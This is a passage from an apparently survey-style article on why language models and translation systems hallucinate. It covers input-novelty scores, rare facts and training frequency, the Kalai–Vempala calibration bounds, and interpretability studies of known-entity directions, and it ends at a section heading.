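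A change of domain is therefore not necessary for hallucination. Some of these sentences may still have been unusual for their domain, but the researchers did not test a density score that could have shown this. Length-adjusted sequence probability was the best of the tested detectors that needed no human translation. A rule that flagged translations with almost no overlap with the human version, taken from earlier research on domain shift, found only 2 cases among the 1.3 million. The ranking of detectors may not apply to other languages. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on 18 translation directions and found that conclusions based on a single language pair largely did not hold.

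Many of the hallucinations were also easy to correct. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations flagged by sequence probability, generated ten alternatives to each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one that a quality estimator rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell by about two-thirds. The model could evidently translate most of these sentences, so missing knowledge was not the main problem. A score based only on the input would be the same for the failed and successful attempts.

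Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that particular patterns of noise in the training data can produce hallucinations on unaltered inputs. An input therefore need not be unusual to trigger this kind of hallucination. They also linked hallucinations on slightly altered inputs to the memorization of rare training examples.

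### Removing unfamiliar inputs

If novelty predicts bad translations, discarding unfamiliar inputs should improve the average quality of the rest. Darrin and colleagues tested this in *RAINPROOF* with small translation models, each built for a single language pair. They tested domain shifts by giving Spanish and German models material such as medical and parliamentary text, and language shifts by giving a model a language it was not built for, such as Catalan for a Spanish model. They set each filter to keep about 80% of familiar inputs.

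The table compares three of their filters. The nearest-reference filter averages the model's next-word probabilities over its reply and finds the most similar average in a reference sample. The last column gives the change in BLEU for the unfamiliar inputs that passed the filter, compared with all the unfamiliar inputs.

| Shift | Filter | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs removed | Change in BLEU |
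|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Input, Mahalanobis distance | 0.78 | 62.7% | −0.1 |
| Domain | Nearest reference | 0.86 | 63.1% | −5.9 |
| Domain | Sequence probability | 0.73 | 24.2% | +4.3 |
| Language | Input, Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 60.1% | +2.3 |
| Language | Nearest reference | 0.88 | 57.0% | +6.4 |
| Language | Sequence probability | 0.78 | 64.6% | +4.1 |

On domain shifts, the Mahalanobis filter removed nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar inputs, but the model translated the inputs it kept no better than the whole set. The nearest-reference filter recognized unfamiliar inputs more reliably, yet BLEU fell from 43.3 to 37.4 on the inputs it kept. This filter had discarded inputs that the model translated well and kept ones that it translated badly, which Darrin and colleagues say can happen with a detector.

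They make the same criticism of sequence probability, but their evidence for it is mixed. Among unfamiliar inputs, sequence probability's correlation with one quality measure had the wrong sign. Filtering by it still raised BLEU on both kinds of shift, although they had given the translator extra tuning for this filter.

The domain filters could not improve scores much, because the translators did almost as well on the unfamiliar domains (a BLEU of 43.3) as on the familiar test sentences (46.9). The models' training data may well have included similar texts. Language shifts lowered scores much more (a BLEU of 18.3 against 60.5), so removing most of those inputs raised the overall average even when a filter was poor at choosing among them. Many of these failures were not hallucinations. For example, the Spanish model copied "Bon any nou!", Catalan for "Happy New Year!", instead of translating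 it.

### One center for several kinds of text

Darrin and colleagues also point out that the Mahalanobis distance describes the reference sample with a single mean and covariance, which works poorly if the embeddings form several clusters. They plotted the encoder's embeddings for their translators and found such clusters.

For example, suppose each embedding were a single number. Half of the reference sample consists of legal texts centered at −5, and half consists of chats centered at 5, each with a variance of 1. The combined sample has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A typical legal text gets a squared distance of 25/26, or about 0.96. A text at 0 is five standard deviations from the center of either group, but it gets a distance of zero, so it would score as more familiar than a typical legal text.

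The nearest-reference filter does not rely on a single center, which may be why it recognized domain shifts better than the Mahalanobis distance did. However, it also uses output probabilities instead of hidden states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering.

### Larger models and scarce languages

Newer translation systems are trained on much more varied text, which seems to have weakened the effect of domain on hallucination. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied M2M-100, a family of models trained on about 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. In the low-resource languages they compared (those with little training data), the largest model hallucinated on 0.6% of medical sentences and 1.0% of Wikipedia sentences. They suggest that such varied training data leaves few domains unfamiliar.

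Language had a far larger effect. In a wider test of translation into and out of English, the largest model's average hallucination rate was 11.2% for low-resource languages, 0.03% for those with a moderate amount of data and zero for those with the most. The median for low-resource languages was 2.2%, so a few of them account for much of the average. The model also relied less on the source when translating to or from low-resource languages, consistent with the detachment that Wang and Sennrich describe.

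Large language models still translate less widely used languages much worse than common ones. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic-related text in 36 languages. Translating into English, GPT-5.4 scored 53 BLEU from Spanish, 47 from Swahili and 5 from Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Some systems scored below 5 when translating from English into languages such as Dinka, which Bansal and colleagues interpret as a sign of hallucination in the language models. The medical subject did not prevent good translation in widely used languages, but the test has been public since 2020 and some systems may have seen it in training.

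*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a similar gap. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 91.0 on high-resource languages and 75.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 on the low-resource languages. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured how much of a model's vocabulary appears in text from each language, as a rough sign of how well its training covered that language. Low coverage went with poor translations for nearly all of their 15 systems, again in a comparison between groups of texts.

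Direct evidence about hallucination in language models is less consistent. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) had people check five models' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language. With ordinary prompts, 15% to 17% of translations typically contained hallucinated or inconsistent content. Adding information about Sylheti to the prompt reduced the rate to about 13%. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), which studied translation from English, describes natural hallucinations as very rare. The Sylheti study also counted inconsistent content, which may explain part of the difference.

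The results also conflict outside translation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes one study of free-form writing in 19 languages that found much worse hallucination in low-resource languages, and another study of 30 languages and six model families that found no notable correlation between hallucination and the amount of data available.

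Unfamiliar subject matter can still make translations worse within a single language. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested commercial language models on the Ancient Greek of the physician Galen. The models translated his explanatory prose very well, but their performance collapsed as the density of rare technical terms increased. A few such terms may barely change an averaged embedding.

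## Ordinary questions about rarely mentioned facts

"In what city was the poet Dante born?" and "In what city was the poet Anselm Tarrow born?" are both ordinary questions, and they differ only in the name. Tarrow is invented, but he can stand for any minor poet who appears in a handful of documents. A language model will almost certainly answer the first question correctly. It is much more likely to name a plausible but wrong city for a real poet as obscure as Tarrow, because the training text contained Dante's birthplace many times and the obscure poet's hardly ever. Studies since 2022 have found that accuracy falls steeply as facts become rarer, and a mathematical argument explains why some of these errors occur without any distribution shift. Density scores do not measure this kind of rarity, although a rare name may affect them.

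### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on a question with the number of training documents relevant to it. They took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and gave the models no supporting text. They used a program to identify people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question, they then counted the documents that mentioned both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the Dante question.

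On TriviaQA, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000. These counts are approximate. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. A count of ten may therefore mean the model saw the answer only three or four times.

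Questions about rarely mentioned facts might be harder in themselves, so Kandpal and colleagues ran two checks. People who could see the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but changed little on those that had few, which the first model had mostly answered wrongly. The second model trained on about 30% less text, which made it slightly worse in general, but the drop was largest where the deletions removed the most evidence. The wording of the questions stayed the same, so a change in the prompts cannot explain the new errors.

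GPT-Neo models were less accurate on rare facts than on common ones, but this reversed when they received the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. They could evidently understand questions about obscure subjects, but could not answer them from what they had learned in training.

### Popularity and PopQA

In the same period, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, asked whether errors can be predicted from the question alone. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. The questions cover 16 types of relationship, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and each type has a fixed template, so two questions of the same type differ only in their subject. The researchers used each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often people discuss it on the web.

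GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the best version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models.

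A correlation of 0.4 leaves many exceptions, so a rare subject does not always lead to a wrong answer. Some exceptions came from questions that a model could answer by guessing. For questions about a subject's country, accuracy was high and had no clear relation to popularity, probably because names often suggest the country.

Popularity was still useful as a warning of likely errors. Mallen and colleagues built a system that looked up a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. It improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Selective lookup worked better than looking everything up because retrieved passages sometimes misled large models on questions about popular subjects that they would otherwise have answered correctly. Like input novelty, popularity can be measured before the model writes anything, but it requires only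 page views, not an embedding.

### Newer models

The models in those two studies are old, but the gap between common and rare facts persists. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured it in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The study searched the training text for exact matches to entity names and compared frequent entities with those that appeared only once. The questions were multiple-choice, and guessing would get 25% right.

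| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities seen once | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 32.9 |
| 13 billion parameters | 87.7% | 60.9% | 26.8 |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24.0 |

Unlike in the PopQA results, the larger models improved more on rare entities than on frequent ones. That may be partly because they had little room to improve on frequent ones, and because choosing among four answers is easier than producing one. Exact matching also misses paraphrases and indirect mentions, so the models may have had more evidence about some "seen once" entities than the count includes.

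Answers about rare entities were also less stable. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered the same question repeatedly, its most common answer made up 93% of the responses for frequent entities and 74% for entities seen once.

A model can also fail to produce a rare fact it has learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted a stored fact as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without that passage. The questions used two phrasings and asked about each fact in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

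Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered immediately, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning first raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, so storage may be worse for facts from more obscure sources.

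These results weaken the argument that unfamiliar inputs cause errors because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's extra failures on rare facts involved facts it had stored. It recalled many of them when it reasoned first, even though the question was the same and therefore equally novel. Calderon and colleagues also compared questions worded much like the Wikipedia text with more natural versions, and found no significant effect on accuracy in any of 104 tests. Accuracy therefore depended on which fact a question asked for and in which direction, but not detectably on its phrasing.

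Frequency is not a complete explanation either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by the popularity of their subjects. Only 5% were correct in the least popular group, but 48% were still wrong in the most popular one. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that the effect of popularity depends on the model. Between 51% and 54% of Llama 4 Scout's statements were correct in each of three popularity groups, although the model produced very few of the known facts about the subjects in any group. *LMEnt* (2025), which links entity mentions in training text to what models learn, concludes that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns or forgets. When a fact appears during training may also matter.

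### Errors without any distribution shift

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave models further training on documents about particular entities and found that prior frequency was the strongest predictor of whether a model acquired or kept the facts. This was true even for an OLMo model whose additional text came from the same distribution as its original training data, so the result could not be explained by rare facts coming from kinds of text that the model seldom saw.

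*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that certain errors are unavoidable even in ideal conditions. In Kalai and Vempala's setting, the world does not change, the training text contains no falsehoods, and the model writes without a prompt. They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They also assume that each document contains at most one such fact, that possible false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that all statements absent from the training text are equally likely to be true.

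Their argument also requires the model to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some of the true statements in the world are missing from the training text.
2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text.
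3. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones.
4. Since most of the unseen statements are false, most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

The Good-Turing estimate, an old statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the size of the missing part. If many facts appear only once, a larger sample would probably contain many new ones.

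Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an answer, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

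The theorem assumes that the questions in training and in use come from the same distribution, so the result does not depend on distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues list shift as a separate source of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model may answer it wrongly because its training text contained few questions like it.

### A thousand birthdays

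Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements that each give one person's birthday. Of these, 200 are about people who appear only once, and the other 800 are about 100 people who appear eight times each. The share of statements about people who appear only once, s, is then 200/1,000, or 20%.

If we remove one statement at random, the chance that its subject appears nowhere in the other 999 is exactly 20%. So about 200 of every 1,000 new questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Each guess at one of these birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that answers every question should make about 199 errors, even if it has memorized its training text perfectly.

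These errors are about people the model never saw, but it could in principle have learned the 200 birthdays that appeared once. Ye and colleagues' results are about facts like those 200, and the OLMo models answered well above chance. When the model fails to learn or recall a fact it saw only once, that adds to the errors in this example.

Kalai and colleagues obtain the same 20% by comparing writing true statements with judging whether statements are true. In a test with equal numbers of true birthday statements and random false ones, one fifth of the statements would concern people the model has never seen. No method can judge those better than chance, so the model will misjudge at least 10% of the test. The researchers prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of misjudgment, which gives 20%.

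With only 1,000 examples, the theorem itself guarantees nothing, because the third term in the formula is about 2.4, far larger than s. With a billion examples and the same share seen once, that term falls to 0.005 and the bound becomes

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.005 − δ ≈ 0.19 − δ

A calibrated model would then err on at least about 19% of such questions. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model errs on only about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact. The 2023 version of the bound is of little use for birthdays because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods. That ratio is 1/364, so the bound is reduced by 0.82.

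Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

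They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data, in some cases only 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without changing the share of facts seen once. In experiments that included language models trained on biographies, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Because the set of facts in the training data stayed the same, the reduction is hard to explain if unfamiliar inputs are the only cause of hallucination.

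### Where the bound does not apply

The bound does not mean that every language model must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial exception, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It can avoid errors because it is not calibrated. In the birthday example, a model that declined all 200 questions about unseen people would make no errors on them, while one that guessed would make about 199. The questions and their density scores would be the same for both models. Current models differ in how often they guess, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give no credit for declining to answer.

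Miscalibration alone does not prevent errors, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, any model that gives enough probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. A model can avoid this by repeating what it has seen or by declining to answer.

Even small models can learn to decline questions they are likely to get wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used the average log probability of a model's own answers to find such questions, then trained the model to abstain on them. In six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this signal separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. Training the models to abstain reduced hallucination, and abstentions replaced about seven wrong answers for every right one. Further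 training on the difficult questions without teaching the models to abstain did not help.

The bound also covers only arbitrary facts. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for a model to fail on sums it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references either, because the titles of published articles usually appear in many places. They suggest looking for another cause, such as limited capacity. They also find no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document supplied with the request, because a system could check its output against that document and discard any errors.

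### Rare facts and unfamiliar prompts

A defender of density scores could reply that a rarely mentioned fact, such as an obscure poet's birthplace, is new or nearly new to the model, so a novelty score should flag questions about it.

This reply confuses a fact's novelty, meaning that the training text rarely or never states it, with a prompt's novelty, meaning that its embedding lies far from those in the reference sample. Density scores measure the prompt's novelty. They are calculated without counting training documents and, when they use only the input, without the correct answer. Agnimo and colleagues likewise recommend reading these distances as signals of familiarity or distribution shift, not as measures of confidence in a response.

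An obscure name can change the score, but the effect is probably small because the embedding is an average over the question's tokens. Most current language models compute each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so the two questions about poets have identical hidden states up to the name. Suppose each question has twelve tokens, four of them in the name. If the new name shifts those four hidden states equally and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shifts by a third as much. Because the Mahalanobis distance is squared, a shift away from the mean adds only a ninth as much to the score as it would if the embedding came from the name alone.

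The reference sample can reduce the effect further. If it contains questions about hundreds of different poets, its embeddings will vary widely in the directions that distinguish names, so an unusual name will add less to the score. Using the relative distance may reduce the effect again, since a rare name is also unusual in the background sample. Agnimo and colleagues say that subtraction is meant to separate task-specific novelty from general rarity, so it could remove some of the information useful here.

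The next table shows how three changes would affect a fact's rarity and a prompt's novelty. The density score entries are expectations based on the formula, not measurements.

| Change | How often training text states the fact | Density score of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Dante with an obscure poet | Falls sharply | May change little if the reference sample has similar questions |
| Ask about Dante in an unusual format | Stays the same | Can rise sharply |
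| Train a new model without the documents that give Dante's birthplace, but keep others about him | Falls sharply | Has little reason to change |

Kandpal and colleagues found that, across all questions, accuracy rose with the number of documents that mentioned the entity in the question, whether or not they mentioned the answer. But this relationship disappeared among questions whose question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. The researchers conclude that counting mentions of the question entity alone predicts accuracy only because common entities also tend to appear together more often. Even a perfect measure of a name's familiarity would therefore have been of little use for ranking the rarest facts, where warnings are most needed.

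A name's familiarity can still help separate well-known subjects from obscure ones, as PopQA shows. These studies compared accuracy with document counts or popularity, not with density scores, so they don't show how much such a score reflects a name's rarity. The hidden states at the name may indicate whether it is familiar, even if averaging them over the whole question obscures the difference.

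## What models register about familiar and unfamiliar names

Since 2024, researchers have found individual directions in language models' hidden states that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it cannot. Shifting the hidden states along these directions can make a model decline a question about a famous athlete or invent facts about a nonexistent one. A density score may miss the difference between a famous poet and an obscure one because it relies on distances computed over thousands of directions at once. Measuring the individual directions detects errors better but still misses many about well-known subjects, because a model can recognize a name without having learned the answer.

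### Finding the directions

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for attributes of each, such as a film's director. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels are approximate because a model can correctly guess an attribute of an unfamiliar entity.

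The individual entries of a hidden state are hard to interpret because each tends to contribute to many unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Most directions are inactive on any given text, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. The search had four steps:

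1. Record the hidden state at the last token of each name.
2. For each direction, find the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it is active.
3. Subtract one share from the other. A direction active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 75 points.
4. Repeat this for players, films, cities and songs, and rank each direction by its worst score of the four, so that one that works only for films ranks low.

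The best directions came from the middle layers. One was active on well-known titles such as "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on the altered versions "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" in otherwise identical sentences.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested these directions on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" direction was active on 53% of the songs and the "known" direction on 6%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. The directions therefore respond to unfamiliarity in general, but they miss many cases.

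On ordinary web text, the researchers found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between a direction's activity and the probability of the token. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the directions only track how predictable tokens are, which would separate obscure names from familiar ones because obscure names contain less predictable tokens.

### Changing the directions changes the answers

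To test whether the directions affect a model's behavior, the researchers then asked Gemma 2 2B's chat version 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden states, from the end of the name onward, raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, and adding the "known" direction reduced them slightly. For example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but invented an answer after the researchers added the "known" direction.

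Part of the effect comes from how the model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads in the later layers copy attributes from the name to the position where the answer begins, and they give less weight to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to a famous name reduced that weight, and adding the "known" direction to an obscure name increased it.

This is causal evidence, but the interventions were large, about twice the normal size of the hidden state, and the results depended on their strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin. With a moderate amount of the "unknown" direction added, it replied that it lacked the information, but at some higher strengths it described a professional soccer player. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, where adding the "known" direction did not reduce refusals.

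Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, since detecting whether a model recognizes a name is different from predicting whether it will make an error. They used hidden states from just after the question and before the answer, and left out questions the model declined to answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best direction had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this direction was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

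### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model, used it to trace how internal features influence one another, and tested the results by changing the features in the original model.

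Their main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model does not associate with any sport. When the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, it completed the sentence with pickleball. When they asked the same thing as a question in a chat, it apologized and replied that it had no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Declining is therefore the default, a result that Anthropic called counter-intuitive.
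2. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default, strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" features.
4. With the default suppressed, the model can answer "basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, and in some cases chess. When they inhibited those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

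The suppression can also occur when the model doesn't know the answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined to answer. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model could not recall one of his papers, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar names would have missed this error.

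The account is incomplete. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features during the Jordan question did not make the model decline, and most of the interventions worked only when they were strong. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes.

### Traces of training frequency

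If hidden states distinguish known from unknown names, they might also reflect how often the training text mentioned a fact. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this with about two dozen types of fact, such as the instrument a musician plays. For each type, they fitted a linear formula that converts the hidden state of a subject (Miles Davis) into the hidden state that yields the answer (trumpet). They used the formula to edit the subject's hidden state to try to make the model give a different answer, such as guitar. The share of edits that worked shows how well the formula describes the way the model recalls that type of fact.

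Across the types of fact, the share of edits that worked correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and answer appeared together in training. It correlated less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Nearly all edits worked once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. But a model can recall rarer facts without such a simple formula. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B matched stars to their constellations with 84% accuracy, even though the pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average and only 44% of the edits worked for those facts.

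Merullo and colleagues also used these measurements to estimate how often terms had appeared in the training text. Their estimates for answer terms were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time, but their estimates of how often the subject and answer had appeared together were barely better than always guessing the average. This seriously limits the measurements' use for predicting errors, because accuracy depends more on how often the pair appears than on how often either name does. Some of the measurements also require the correct answer, so they cannot warn of an error when the answer is unknown.

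### Judging a question before answering it

Another approach uses the model's own estimate of whether it can answer. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) ask a model whether it can answer a question accurately, with an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No", and compute the probability of "Yes" without generating any text. Their score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of this probability, computed from hidden states at several layers and tokens, with the most weight on the last layer and last token. Like input novelty, it gives a question one score regardless of the eventual answer, but it needs no reference sample.

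The researchers compared it with several other scores, including the perplexity of the question. Perplexity also measures novelty, since it is high when the wording is unexpected, but it uses token probabilities instead of embeddings. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the model answers wrongly from those it answers correctly.

| Model | Score | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
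|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Internal Confidence | 0.647 | 0.607 | 0.539 |
| Phi-3-mini | Question perplexity | 0.618 | 0.577 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Internal Confidence | 0.687 | 0.581 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.1 | Question perplexity | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | Internal Confidence | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.668 |
| Qwen2.5 | Question perplexity | 0.591 | 0.601 | 0.540 |

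On trivia, the advantage of Internal Confidence grew from 0.03 in the smallest model to 0.13 in the largest. The difference in PRR for the largest model was wider, at 0.433 against 0.178. Internal Confidence had little or no advantage on science questions. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and the best AUROC was only 0.719.

The score can be useful even if a model is overconfident. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B leaned toward "Yes" when they asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity. The score can still rank questions if the probability of "Yes" is higher for the ones the model can answer, whether or not the probabilities are accurate.

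The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On mathematics questions, it took the largest model 0.3 seconds per question, while scores that require a generated answer took from about 10 to 180 seconds. The best of those scores, sequence probability, had an AUROC of 0.685, only slightly above Internal Confidence at 0.668. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Internal Confidence generally performs worse than scores computed from an answer.

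### Why a distance can miss the signal

Uninformative dimensions can hide even a signal that is easy to detect on its own. For example, suppose an embedding has 4,096 dimensions, each rescaled so that known names have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Unknown names have the same distribution except in one dimension, where their mean is 5.

For known names, each dimension adds 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance on average, with a variance of 2. The total therefore averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.5. The shift adds 5² = 25 to the average for unknown names, just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Their standard deviation rises slightly, to about 91.

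The difference in score between a random unknown name and a random known one averages 25, with a standard deviation of about 128. It is positive about 58% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58.

| Score | Average difference | Standard deviation of the difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance over all 4,096 dimensions | 25 | 128 | 0.58 |
| Value in the shifted dimension alone | 5 | 1.4 | 0.9998 |

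The distance separates the groups poorly when the total squared shift is small compared with the ordinary variation in the other dimensions, regardless of how many dimensions shift. A shift of half a standard deviation in each of 100 dimensions also adds 25 to the distance, and a score that summed those dimensions would again separate the groups almost perfectly. If seven dimensions each shifted by 5 standard deviations, the distance would rise by 175 on average and its AUROC would be about 0.91.

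It is unclear how large the shift is in real models, but some evidence suggests that a small part of the hidden state can be enough to detect errors. *HalluSAE* (2026) detected hallucinations better than earlier methods with 100 sparse features, about a thirty-sixth as many as one of those methods used. Some of the features corresponded to particular kinds of error, such as changed numbers or confused names.

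The calculation assumes that the dimensions are independent and normally distributed, that their means and variances are known exactly, and that familiarity affects only one of them. Real embeddings don't fully meet these assumptions. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of image models' embeddings vary strongly, which severely violates the normality assumption.

Two other simplifications in the example make the distance look more effective than it would be in practice. The reference sample contains only known names, but a sample of ordinary questions would contain obscure ones too. If half the names were unknown, the mean in the shifted dimension would be 2.5, equally far from both groups, and the distance could not separate them. The example also ignores averaging across tokens. If only one token in a twelve-token question carried the shift, and the tokens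 varied independently, the shift in the average would be about 1.4 standard deviations instead of 5, adding only about 2 to the distance.

The relative distance can fix the problem. In a 2021 simulation by Ren and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar examples differed in only one of many dimensions. The plain distance had an AUROC of 0.83, and subtracting the background distance raised it to 1.00. But the simulated reference and background samples were almost identical in every other dimension. General web text and a set of trivia questions probably differ in many dimensions unrelated to whether a name is familiar, so the subtraction would cancel less of the irrelevant distance.

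The comparison is also somewhat unfair to distance, because an ordinary density score uses no labels, while Ferrando and colleagues used labeled examples of known and unknown entities to find which dimension to read. Distance scores trained on labeled answers have a similar advantage.

### Errors built on real associations

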